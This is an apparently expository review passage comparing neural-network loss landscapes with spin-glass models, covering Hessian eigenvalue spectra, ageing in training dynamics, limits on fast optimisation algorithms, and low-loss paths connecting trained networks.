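In a trained network the loss hardly changes along most directions, whereas at an isolated minimum it rises in every direction. Known symmetries explain only a small part of this flatness. In the network with 70 hidden units, rescaling the weights into and out of each unit gives 70 flat directions, while having more weights than the examples constrain gives 46,660. Sagun and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the picture of isolated basins at the bottom of the landscape may be misleading.

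A zero eigenvalue does not prove that a minimum is connected to others. For example, the function $x^4$ has zero curvature at its only minimum but rises on both sides. Training runs also do not end exactly at minima. Sagun and colleagues found small negative eigenvalues long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably.

The spin-glass model doesn't match the curvature of trained networks even in the steep directions. The mapping of Choromanska and colleagues reduces 392,500 weights to about 626 coordinates, so it gives no prediction for more than 99% of the directions. If those coordinates are the steep directions, the steep part of the spectrum should look like a semicircle of several hundred eigenvalues. In real networks it consists of about as many outliers as there are classes, and their sizes depend on the data.

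### Eigenvalue spacings and the Random Energy Model

Random-matrix theory does describe the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix with diagonal entries $a$ and $c$ and off-diagonal entry $b$ has eigenvalues that differ by

$$\sqrt{(a-c)^2 + 4b^2}.$$

A symmetric 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries $a$ and $c$ and off-diagonal entry $b$ has two equal eigenvalues only if $a = c$ and $b = 0$. Very small gaps between eigenvalues are rare in a random symmetric matrix because both conditions must nearly hold. In a large one, about 0.8% of the gaps between neighboring eigenvalues are smaller than a tenth of the local average, compared with 9.5% for independent random numbers.

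Baskerville, Granziol and Keating measured the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues in the Hessians of several trained networks and found close agreement with the random-matrix prediction, even though the overall distribution of eigenvalues is far from a semicircle. The same spacings occur in very many kinds of large random matrix, not only those from spin-glass models, and physicists first observed them in the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. The agreement therefore suggests that the Hessian has no special structure on the finest scale, which is a much weaker claim than that the loss is a p-spin energy.

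In 2019, Fort and Ganguli used the Random Energy Model as part of a model of the landscape's local geometry. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and gives each class a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If the logits are independent draws from a bell curve, these probabilities match those of the Random Energy Model, with classes in place of configurations. Training makes the logits larger, which has the same effect as cooling, and the probability eventually freezes, meaning that it concentrates on one class.

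With $C$ classes, freezing sets in when the logits' standard deviation reaches about $\sqrt{2\ln C}$, which is 2.1 for ten classes and 3.7 for a thousand. The change is gradual with so few classes. The curvature of the loss with respect to the logits depends on terms such as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a class's probability, so it shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. This helps explain why the landscape becomes flatter late in training. However, the random energies in this model are a network's outputs for one input, so the model does not imply that the training loss has many isolated minima.

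### An explanation from symmetry

A shortage of examples can't fully explain the near-zero eigenvalues. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that these eigenvalues persist when examples far outnumber weights, and that the same pattern appears in very small networks, where results about large random matrices don't apply.

Arjevani's explanation starts from a nearby network that is more symmetric than the trained one. If a network treats $k$ classes exactly alike, swapping two classes leaves the Hessian unchanged. A simple example of such symmetry is the $k \times k$ matrix with $a$ on the diagonal and $b$ everywhere else, which has one eigenvalue $a + (k-1)b$ and $k-1$ equal eigenvalues $a - b$. A small departure from symmetry splits the equal eigenvalues into $k-1$ slightly different values.

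For a ReLU network with three layers of weights and data from 15 clusters, a small change to the setting gives a symmetric network. Only 29 eigenvalues of its Hessian are well away from zero. Returning to the original setting splits a group of 14 equal eigenvalues into 14 separate outliers. The number of outliers therefore follows from the number of classes, without random couplings. Arjevani worked out this analysis in detail for small fully connected networks but has so far only sketched it for transformers.

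### Measurements on language models

Since 2025, researchers have been able to estimate these spectra for language models with tens of billions of weights. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) used ten Lanczos steps to study a 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had derived from Llama. On text from Wikipedia, all but about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ of the spectrum lay in one peak near zero. The remainder corresponds to about 50 of the 70 billion directions. Granziol cautions that the method can't distinguish exactly flat directions from nearly flat ones.

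The spectrum also depended on the input text. On random input, a trained language model's spectrum had a peak near zero, sharp edges and no outliers, and in one case resembled a squashed semicircle. On real news articles, the spectrum of a model with 1.5 billion weights had outliers and a slowly decaying tail. This comparison suggests that the mapping to the p-spin model, by assuming random inputs, removes the features that distinguish real spectra. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also reports power-law spectra in both convolutional networks and language models.

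The 70-billion-weight model also had large negative eigenvalues, down to about $-82{,}000$, while its largest positive eigenvalue was about $21{,}000$. There are no negative eigenvalues at a minimum. But the text used for the measurement may differ from the training data, and a model could be at a minimum of its training loss without being at a minimum of the measured loss. For a model in the Pythia family, whose training data are public, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used a larger sample of those data, but they remained on Wikipedia text.

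Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended the method to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights and again found very large negative eigenvalues, on text that may not have been in the model's training set. The method estimates curvature from gradients at two nearby points, so the result depends on the distance between them, called the step size. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the spectrum had clear outliers at step sizes between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, but looked like that of a random matrix at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$.

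## Training dynamics compared with the relaxation of a spin glass

Spin-glass theory predicts the course of the descent as well as properties of its endpoint, such as the final loss and Hessian spectrum. After sudden cooling, a p-spin model slows down as it ages, and its energy stalls at the threshold, above the ground state. Large networks slow down in a similar way, but their loss keeps falling until it is close to zero, and then the ageing stops. Networks too small to fit their data behave more like the spin glass.

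### A suddenly cooled p-spin model

Physicists call sudden cooling a quench. After it, the spins follow Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random kicks that are weaker at lower temperatures. To measure how fast the system changes, one lets it run for a waiting time $t_w$, records the configuration, and compares it with the configuration a time $t$ later. The mean-square displacement between the two is

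$$\Delta(t_w, t_w+t) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \big(\sigma_i(t_w) - \sigma_i(t_w+t)\big)^2 .$$

On the sphere this equals $2(1-C)$, where $C$ is the overlap of the two configurations. This quantity is 0 if nothing has moved and 2 if the configurations are unrelated.

Cugliandolo and Kurchan (1993), in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, worked out what happens at long times when the dimension is infinite. Soon after the recording, the spins jitter around their recorded positions and the overlap settles at a plateau value $q$. Once $t$ becomes comparable with $t_w$, the overlap falls again:

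$$C(t_w, t_w+t) = q\left(\frac{t_w}{t_w+t}\right)^{\nu},$$

where $\nu$ lies between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the two times matters. The overlap between the configurations at times 100 and 200 is the same as between those at times 1,000 and 2,000, so a system ten times as old takes ten times as long to change by the same amount. This is ageing.

For three spins per term, Cugliandolo and Kurchan's equation for the plateau reduces to $q(1-q)^2 = T^2/3$, in units where ageing sets in below a temperature of 0.612. At $T = 0.5$ this gives $q \approx 0.64$, so the mean-square displacement levels off at about 0.72 before rising towards 2. The overlap eventually goes to zero, however long the waiting time. They conclude that the system explores deeper and deeper traps but never settles in one.

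As the spin glass relaxes, its energy approaches a threshold above which practically all critical points are saddles. For $p = 3$ and a final temperature near zero, the threshold is $-1.633$ per dimension. Lower minima exist, but the barriers around them take exponentially long to cross. The relaxation slows because the system has fewer ways down as its energy falls, and the remaining ones are nearly flat, not because it has to cross barriers.

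Thirty years later, *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (Sellke, 2023) proved the prediction about the energy. From any starting point, even one chosen with knowledge of the couplings, a sufficiently cold system comes within a small margin of the threshold in a time that does not depend on $N$, then stays at least that low for a time exponential in $N$. If the starting point does not depend on the couplings, the system gets no lower than the threshold in any time that stays fixed as $N$ grows.

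The proof that the system gets this far follows its progress in short steps. Where the loss is steep, the descent outweighs the random kicks. Where it is almost level and the energy is above the threshold, the system is near a saddle where a fixed fraction of directions lead downward. The kicks push it slightly off the saddle in every direction. Displacements along the upward directions stay small, while those along the downward directions grow exponentially, so the energy soon falls.

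Sellke's theorem needs a small amount of noise. He could not show that gradient descent without noise reaches the threshold in a time independent of $N$, but in simulations by Sagun and colleagues, noiseless descents in high dimensions ended just above it.

### The limit for fast algorithms

A method that doesn't imitate thermal motion might reach lower energies. Subag describes one that starts at the centre of the sphere and moves outward in many small steps, each at right angles to the current position and in the direction in which the energy curves downward most steeply.

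We can calculate how far down this leads. Suppose the current point is at squared distance $tN$ from the centre, and let $\xi(t) = t^p$. The eigenvalues of the Hessian there form a semicircle of radius $2\sqrt{\xi''(t)}$, so the most negative one is about $-2\sqrt{\xi''(t)}$. A step of squared length $N\,dt$ in that direction changes the energy by half the curvature times the squared length, which is $-N\sqrt{\xi''(t)}\,dt$. Adding up the steps from the centre to the sphere gives an energy per dimension of

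$$-\int_0^1 \sqrt{\xi''(t)}\,dt = -\sqrt{p(p-1)}\int_0^1 t^{(p-2)/2}\,dt = -2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}} .$$

This is the threshold energy again, so for $p = 3$ the method gets about 98.5% of the way down to the ground state.

Huang and Sellke (2021), in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses*, proved that a large class of algorithms can do no better. The class contains every algorithm whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in the couplings, with a constant that does not grow with $N$. It includes gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, Langevin dynamics for a fixed time (with a suitable boundary), and approximate message passing, an iterative method from spin-glass theory. Such an algorithm gets below the limit with probability at most $e^{-cN}$ for some constant $c$. Only the value of $c$ could be improved, because an algorithm that ignores the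 couplings and always returns the same point succeeds with a probability of this form. Like the later proofs for perceptrons and random equations, the 2021 proof uses a branching family of related problems. It covers even $p$, and Huang and Sellke later extended it to odd $p$.

*Tight Low Degree Hardness for Optimizing Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* (Sellke, 2025) extends the limit to all stable algorithms, including those that compute each coordinate of the output as a polynomial of fixed degree in the couplings. The argument uses the fact that, in the pure model, any point below the threshold where the slope is nearly zero lies in a well, where all but a few directions curve upward. Suppose a stable algorithm could find wells. As the couplings change gradually, each well moves gradually, and the algorithm's output has to move with it. One could therefore start with a well for unrelated couplings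 and follow it while those couplings turn into the ones of interest. Huang and Sellke had already ruled out procedures of this kind, so no such algorithm exists.

Sellke thinks getting past the limit probably takes exponential time. Nobody has proved this for all algorithms, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP.

Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a network reaches the band of low minima. In the pure p-spin model, efficient methods reach only the top edge of that band. This makes little difference for $p = 3$, but under the mapping, training a very deep network would stall well short of the best loss.

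### Mixed models remember where they started

In the pure model, the energy after the quench approaches the same threshold even if the system first reaches equilibrium at any temperature above its dynamical transition. This transition is the temperature at which the equilibrium motion freezes. Slow cooling therefore reaches no lower an energy than sudden cooling.

Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, found that the energy reached by noiseless descent can depend on the starting temperature in a model that mixes three-spin and four-spin terms. They numerically solved the equations of motion for infinite dimension, starting from equilibrium at various temperatures. From temperatures above about 1, the energy approached the model's threshold, $-1.6905$. From lower temperatures that were still above the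 dynamical transition at 0.805, it fell below the threshold, and the system appeared to keep some overlap with its starting configuration. An approximate calculation puts the onset of this memory at a temperature of about 0.91.

The difference arises because the energy of a critical point in a mixed model does not determine its curvature. In both kinds of model, descent approaches marginal minima, whose smallest Hessian eigenvalue is zero. These minima occur only at the threshold energy in the pure model but over a range of energies in a mixed model, where the starting point influences which ones the system approaches.

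The energies in this mixture have covariance $N(R^3 + R^4)/2$ at overlap $R$, so $\xi''(t) = 3t + 6t^2$, and the integral above gives a limit of about $-1.6995$. Fast algorithms can therefore improve on the threshold by at most 0.009 per dimension, or about half a percent.

Folena and colleagues also found that the most numerous minima of the mixed model lie above the threshold, so descent does not end where most of the minima are. This weakens the case for inferring the outcome of training from a count of minima. They expect the mixed model to be typical of a wider class of glass models, and the pure model to be a special case whose symmetry hides these effects. If network losses are like the mixed model, a good choice of initial weights could lead to a lower final loss.

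### Ageing without a rough landscape

Slow dynamics and ageing also occur on landscapes with no barriers at all. Take a single weight $w$ with loss $e^{-w}$, which is approximately the cross-entropy loss of an example that the network already classifies correctly with a large output $w$. The loss is convex and has no minimum. It falls forever as $w$ grows. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $w$ increases at the rate $e^{-w}$, so starting from $w = 0$ we get

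$$w(t) = \ln(1+t), \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{1+t} .$$

The weight moves by about 0.69 between times 100 and 200, and by the same amount between times 1,000 and 2,000. The movement depends on the ratio of the two times, as in the p-spin model.

Ageing in a network is therefore not evidence of a rough landscape. It is more informative to measure where the loss stops falling, whether the displacement has a plateau, and whether the ageing ends.

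### Four networks that reach the bottom

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, made these measurements on four image classifiers: a network with one very wide hidden layer and about 300 million weights, a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, and ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network with about 20 million weights. They trained each with stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate, and in most cases continued long after the network classified every training image correctly. They plotted the loss against the logarithm of the number of steps, which makes slow changes visible.

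During training, the loss was at first roughly constant. It then fell approximately in proportion to the logarithm of time, in several cases more slowly than the energy of a p-spin model. Finally it approached zero and levelled off.

The mean-square displacement of the weights showed the same stages. In the first, the waiting time made no difference. In the second, the weights took longer to move a given distance the longer the network had trained, so the network aged. In the third, the ageing stopped. The remaining differences between waiting times came mainly from the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which changes as training proceeds. Baity-Jesi and colleagues estimated the strength of this noise from how much the gradient varies between training images, and divided the displacements by it. The curves for different waiting times then coincided, and for times that were not too long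 the displacement grew in proportion to time, as it does for a particle diffusing under random kicks alone. They concluded that the weights were drifting at or near the bottom of the landscape.

The evidence is weaker for larger networks. ResNet18 did not train long enough to complete the third stage. In deeper residual networks, displacement grew with time as expected, but the curves overlapped less well, which the researchers attributed to a crude estimate of the noise.

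The p-spin model's displacement curves have a plateau, but those of the four networks did not. More importantly, the p-spin model stalls at the threshold level, whereas the networks reached almost zero loss in an ordinary training run. They therefore can't have crossed barriers that grow in proportion to their size. Such barriers may still exist, since training could have avoided them, and two runs could end in separate valleys.

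The network with one hidden layer also supports the idea that ageing does not require barriers. It resembles a network that Freeman and Bruna proved has no barriers when its hidden layer is wide enough, but it aged like the others. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions.

They then cut the hidden layer of this network to 10 units and trained it on CIFAR-10. Its loss levelled off well above zero. Its displacement curves for different waiting times coincided at short times and separated at long times, as in a glass.

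| | p-spin model, $p = 3$ | Networks that fit their data | Network with 10 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final level | threshold, above the ground state | almost zero loss | loss above zero |
| Short-time displacement | same curve for every waiting time, then a plateau | depends on waiting time during the descent, no plateau | roughly the same curve for every waiting time |
| Ageing | continues | ends in diffusion | present |

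Baity-Jesi and colleagues conjecture that there is an easy phase, in which networks have more weights than they need and poor minima do not affect training, and a hard phase, in which networks have too few weights, the landscape is rough and training gets stuck. One small network is weak evidence for a phase transition, but it agrees with the measurements of the interpolation threshold, where roughness also appeared when networks could no longer fit their examples.

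### Ten thousand small networks

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, ran a larger set of experiments that varied the size of the network and the strength of weight decay. They trained about 10,000 networks, mostly to tell even digits from odd ones in the 60,000 MNIST training images, with each image reduced to ten numbers. The networks had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. Kerr Winter and Janssen compared them with structural glasses, such as window glass, in which the disorder lies in the positions of the particles.

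They first located two transitions. Without weight decay, the final loss dropped from about $10^{-2}$ to about $10^{-10}$ at 0.18 weights per image, or roughly 10,800 weights. This is the interpolation threshold, the counterpart of jamming. The second transition depends on the strength $\lambda$ of a weight-decay term $\frac{\lambda}{2}|W|^2$, where $|W|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Above $\lambda \approx 0.03$, every run ended with all weights near zero, at the bottom of a single bowl. Below it, runs ended at various distances from one another and with various losses. Fyodorov's random landscapes similarly lose their many critical points when the added quadratic bowl becomes strong enough.

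Kerr Winter and Janssen trained each network to a low loss with stochastic gradient descent, then switched to Langevin dynamics, whose noise is easier to compare with heat. They measured the relaxation time, defined as the time until 10% of the weights had moved more than a small fixed distance.

In a glass-forming liquid, the relaxation time grows enormously as the temperature falls towards the glass transition. Each particle is temporarily trapped in a cage formed by its neighbours, which produces a plateau in the displacement. Kerr Winter and Janssen found neither effect in neural networks. At high temperature, the relaxation time of the weights was inversely proportional to the temperature, as it is for weights that diffuse independently. In networks large enough to fit their data, this held at every temperature tested. In smaller networks and networks with weight decay, the relaxation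 time stopped depending on temperature below a certain point, because the slope of the loss then moved the weights more than the noise did. These networks had a short plateau in the displacement at low temperature, but it also appeared at zero temperature, so it was not caused by weights being trapped in cages until random kicks freed them.

Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that networks have no cages because the valleys in their loss landscape have no typical size. A particle's cage is about as wide as the particle, but a valley in weight space can be far longer in some directions than in others.

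The share of weights that had not yet moved the fixed distance fell with time as $t^{-0.48}$, but this exponent can't be used to distinguish a glass from weights that move freely. A simple version of mode-coupling theory, a standard theory of structural glasses, predicts $t^{-0.5}$. If the weights instead diffuse independently with diffusion constant $D$, the share still within the fixed distance $\epsilon$ is $\operatorname{erf}\!\big(\epsilon/\sqrt{4Dt}\big)$, which also falls as $t^{-0.5}$ at long times.

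At low temperature, the weights separated into a slow group and a fast group, as particles do near the glass transition. This happened in all the networks trained on MNIST, including those that fit their data, but on CIFAR-10 it happened only in the small networks and those with weight decay. Fast particles in a glass cluster in space, but weights have no obvious equivalent of spatial neighbours, so the reason for the two groups is unclear. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the separation might help to identify weights to remove without much loss of performance.

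Ageing occurred only at low temperature, in the small networks and those with weight decay. The waiting times ran from 20,000 to 150,000 steps, too narrow a range to test whether ageing depends only on the ratio of times, as it does in the p-spin model. Networks that could fit their data never aged. This is consistent with the ageing that Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw in large networks, which happened while the loss was still falling. Kerr Winter and Janssen began measuring after the loss had reached almost zero, and the networks in the 2018 experiments had also stopped ageing by that stage.

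Many training recipes include weight decay, and any amount of it removes the flat regions of exactly zero loss. The networks with weight decay aged more strongly than the small networks without it. However, Kerr Winter and Janssen measured the motion under weight decay only in networks with 30 units per layer, which are too small to fit the data even without it. Baity-Jesi and colleagues report that explicit regularisation made no significant difference in their larger networks.

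## Paths between trained networks and whether their minima are separated

Large networks reach almost zero loss without crossing high barriers, but two training runs from different seeds could still end in separate valleys. To test this, researchers look for a path between the two trained networks along which the loss stays low. The loss usually rises very high along the straight line between them, but it often hardly rises along a suitable curve.

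### Straight and curved paths

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two trained networks. The point $(1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B$ moves along the straight line between them as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) measures the barrier on this line as

$$\max_{t}\;\Big[L\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B\big) - (1-t)L(\theta_A) - tL(\theta_B)\Big],$$

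the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a steady change from one endpoint's loss to the other's. The barrier in the full sense allows a path of any shape:

$$\min_{\text{paths}}\;\max_{\theta \text{ on the path}} L(\theta) \;-\; \max\big(L(\theta_A), L(\theta_B)\big).$$

Two networks are mode connected if this second quantity is close to zero, and linearly mode connected if a straight line is enough.

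The two barriers can differ even in a tiny network with one input $x$, two ReLU hidden units and the output $a_1\max(0,w_1x) + a_2\max(0,w_2x)$. The two training examples are input 1 with correct output 1 and input $-1$ with correct output $-1$, and the loss is the average squared error. The weights $w_1 = a_1 = 1$, $w_2 = a_2 = -1$ fit both examples. So do the weights with the two units swapped, $w_1 = a_1 = -1$, $w_2 = a_2 = 1$.

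Halfway along the straight line all four weights are zero, so the output is zero and the loss is 1. On any path, straight or curved, $w_1$ must pass through zero on its way from 1 to $-1$. At that point only the other unit is active, and it can fit only one of the two examples, so the loss is at least $\frac12$. The loss never exceeds $\frac12$ on a path that first reduces $a_1$ to zero and then moves the units to their new positions one at a time. The barrier is therefore 1 on the straight line and $\frac12$ on the best path.

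Nobody can check every path between two minima in a large network. Any path a search finds gives an upper limit on the barrier between them, but a failed search doesn't prove that they are separated, because it may have missed a lower path.

### Barriers on paths in the p-spin model

For the p-spin model with $p = 3$, we can work out the energy along the shortest path on the sphere between two typical minima. Their overlap is close to zero, so take it to be exactly zero. A point on the path is $\cos\gamma\,\sigma_0 + \sin\gamma\,\sigma_1$, where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the minima. If we multiply out the cubic energy, the mixed terms are proportional to the slope at one minimum in the direction of the other, which is zero. This leaves

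$$H = \cos^3\!\gamma\; H(\sigma_0) + \sin^3\!\gamma\; H(\sigma_1).$$

Halfway along the path, the energy is 71% as deep as at the ends. For minima at the threshold, it rises from $-1.633$ to $-1.155$ per dimension, or $0.478N$ in total.

Curved paths have lower barriers than the shortest path. *Curvature-driven pathways interpolating between stationary points* (2023) points out that the highest point of the shortest path is not a critical point, so bending the path sideways there lowers the barrier, though it is unclear how far. Ros and Biroli (2018), in *Complexity of energy barriers in mean-field glassy systems*, calculated the barriers for escaping from a given minimum, but described the typical barriers between minima as largely an open question.

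Near the ground state, the layers of critical points set a lower limit on how far a path between minima must climb. This limit is 0.25% of the ground state's depth for $p = 3$, 3.1% for $p = 20$ and 5.3% for $p = 100$. The total barrier grows in proportion to the dimension, but a network's loss is an average and doesn't grow with the number of weights, so the two should be compared as percentages.

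### Low-loss curves between independent runs

The most recent searches for such paths cover transformers, the architecture of current language models. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) introduced a path-finding method for networks trained from different seeds, because earlier methods did not connect such networks reliably. According to *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), this method extended mode connectivity to transformers. The 2026 paper applied it to pairs of models that had learned addition modulo 97. Along the whole path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repetitions. Because the task is very simple, the result is little evidence about large language models.

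The original evidence came from image classifiers. In *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, Freeman and Bruna (2016) trained two networks to the same loss, then trained a third from the midpoint of the line between them until its loss was equally low. If the loss was too high on either of the two new line segments, they repeated the step on that segment. The method connected convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also recurrent networks that predicted the next word of a text. The paths became longer and more crooked as the required loss fell. On CIFAR-10 they were already far from straight at 80% accuracy, which is modest for that dataset.

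Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method that chemists use to find reaction paths. It starts with a chain of networks along the straight line between two trained networks. Gradient descent moves each network in the chain, but only at right angles to the chain, so they can't slide back to the two ends. The method adds networks wherever the loss between neighbours is unexpectedly high.

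They could also replace a poor direct path between two minima with a detour through other minima. Joining a path from A to B with one from B to C gives a path from A to C, whose highest point is the higher of the two paths' highest points. For each architecture they connected ten minima from different random starts. In the deeper networks, any two minima shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images, so the minima were not copies of one another.

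The table gives some of the average training losses they measured. The last column divides the rise by the drop from an untrained network's loss (2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred).

| Network | Dataset | Loss at the minima | Highest loss on the path | Rise as a share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one convolutional layer, 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 5.4% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 0.7% |
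| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 0.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.09% |
| one convolutional layer, 12 channels | CIFAR-100 | 1.617 | 1.903 | 9.6% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 4.5% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 5.6% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.4% |

The barriers are low, but "essentially no barriers" overstates the result for some of these networks. The path between two ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100 passes through a loss of 0.298, about seven times the loss at its ends. Ordinary training reaches that loss after 71 of its 136 passes over the data. The DenseNet results are much harder to reconcile with a spin glass. The mapping of Choromanska and colleagues sets $p$ equal to the number of layers, so a network with a hundred layers should have barriers of at least 5% around its lowest minima. The measured rises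 are 0.09% and 0.4%, and these are upper limits on the barriers.

The trend with width also differs from that in the p-spin model, where the percentage stays fixed as the dimension grows. When Draxler and colleagues widened the one-layer network from 12 to 96 channels, the rise on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.095 to 0.058. On CIFAR-100 it hardly changed, going from 0.286 to 0.276.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found low-loss curves independently and with a simpler method. Their curve is

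$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,\theta_B ,$$

where the single point $\theta$ determines how the curve bends. Training repeatedly picks a random $t$, calculates the gradient of the loss at $\phi(t)$ and moves $\theta$ to lower it. The endpoints stay fixed. The losses below include a small penalty on the size of the weights.

| Network and dataset | Loss at the endpoints | Highest loss on the straight line | Highest loss on the curve |
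|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 |

On three of the straight lines, the loss rises above that of an untrained network, while along the curves it stays close to its level at the endpoints. The curves are also fairly direct, with the one for VGG-16 being 1.55 times as long as the straight line. In a separate experiment, Garipov and colleagues varied the size of the fully connected layers of a small network and found that the gap between the worst point on the curve and the endpoints shrank as the network grew.

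Accuracy alone is a poor test of connection. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, shrinking all the weights towards zero in the right proportions leaves every predicted class unchanged. Any two such networks are therefore joined by a path that passes near the origin and keeps the accuracy of its endpoints. But the loss rises substantially along that path, so this symmetry alone does not explain Garipov and colleagues' result.

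*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that "local optima" is a misnomer for the solutions of trained networks. That is reasonable for large networks that fit their data, but not for all networks. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with three hidden units had high barriers, which disappeared when the researchers added more units.

### The dimension of the zero-loss set

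These searches test a few pairs of networks at a time. A theorem describes the whole set of weights with zero loss. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considered a network with $n$ weights and one output, trained on $d$ examples with distinct inputs, where $n$ is greater than $d$. The activation function must be smooth and the loss must be a sum of squared errors (or of other powers of the errors). Then the zero-loss weights generically form a smooth set of dimension

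$$n - d,$$

if there are any. With $\ell$ outputs, each example sets $\ell$ conditions and the dimension is $n - \ell d$.

"Generically" means that the statement may require an arbitrarily small change to the correct outputs. For example, if a network has output $w_1w_2x$ and its only example has input 1 and correct output 0, the zero-loss weights satisfy $w_1w_2 = 0$. They form two crossing lines, a set that is not smooth at the origin. Changing the correct output to 0.01 turns the lines into a smooth curve of dimension $2 - 1 = 1$.

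The theorem allows the zero-loss set to be empty. Cooper rules this out if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, and the activation function is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. For example, a network with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and one output has 804,865 weights, including biases. If it is trained on 1,000 images, its zero-loss set has dimension 803,865. At points in this set where the 1,000 conditions for fitting the images are independent, the Hessian has 1,000 positive eigenvalues and all the others are zero. The spherical p-spin model, by contrast, has only one or two isolated ground states.

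A high-dimensional set can still be disconnected. In the two-weight network, the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$ has two branches with a barrier between them. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2020) describes the zero-loss set as "possibly disconnected". Other researchers have proved that it is connected under stronger assumptions. Cooper also shows that no local minimum is isolated if every hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. Networks in practice are much narrower, and several groups have proved that deep nonlinear networks have poor local minima under assumptions that some real networks satisfy.

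The theorem also doesn't cover cross-entropy or training with weight decay, where the loss never reaches exactly zero. The curves of Garipov and colleagues are evidence for these cases.

### Copies of a minimum and a spare hidden unit

A layer of 512 different hidden units has

$$512! \approx 3.5 \times 10^{1166}$$

equivalent orderings, and so as many copies of every minimum. With three hidden layers of this width the number is about $10^{3500}$.

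These copies are still not exponentially many in the sense of spin-glass theory. Two neighbouring layers of $m$ units have $m^2$ weights between them, but the logarithm of $m!$ grows only like $m\ln m$. The logarithm per weight is about 0.010 for $m = 512$ and tends to zero as the layers widen. In the p-spin model with $p = 3$, the logarithm of the number of minima is 0.013 per dimension at any large dimension. The copies also come from the network's architecture, so they exist whatever the training data are.

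Whether barriers separate the copies can depend on a single unit. In the network with two hidden units, swapping the units costs a rise of $\frac12$. Add a third unit whose output weight is zero, and the swap costs nothing:

1. Change the spare unit's input weight until it equals that of unit 1. The output stays the same because the spare unit's output weight is zero.
2. Transfer unit 1's output weight gradually to the spare unit. Both units compute the same number, so the output again stays the same.
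3. Unit 1 is now free. Give it the input weight of unit 2, and then transfer unit 2's output weight to it.
4. Unit 2 is now free and can take over the role of the original unit 1 from the spare unit in the same way.

At the end, units 1 and 2 have traded places, the third unit is spare again and the loss has been zero throughout.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved a general version for smooth activation functions. If a network reaches zero loss at only one point, apart from reordering its units, and can't do so with any unit removed, then its zero-loss points are isolated copies of one another. Adding one unit to each layer joins these points into one connected set. For example, a network with three hidden units has 6 isolated zero-loss points, and adding a fourth unit turns them into a connected set of 60 flat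 pieces.

Global minima can be hard to find even when they are connected. Şimşek and colleagues trained student networks to copy a teacher with four hidden units, from 50 random starts. Students with five units reached a global minimum in only some of the runs, while those with 45 units always did. Şimşek and colleagues explain this by counting critical points. Just above the minimal width, the flat pieces made of non-global critical points far outnumber those made of global minima, and in very wide networks the reverse is true.

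Freeman and Bruna proved that wide networks have low barriers even between different solutions. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on the output weights, and it applies to the loss averaged over all possible data. In a wide layer, many units must point in nearly the same direction. Merging them raises the loss only slightly and leaves spare units, which can form a small network that performs well by itself. The loss is convex in the output weights alone, so shifting these weights to the small network causes no further rise. The same steps in reverse lead from the small network to the second solution.

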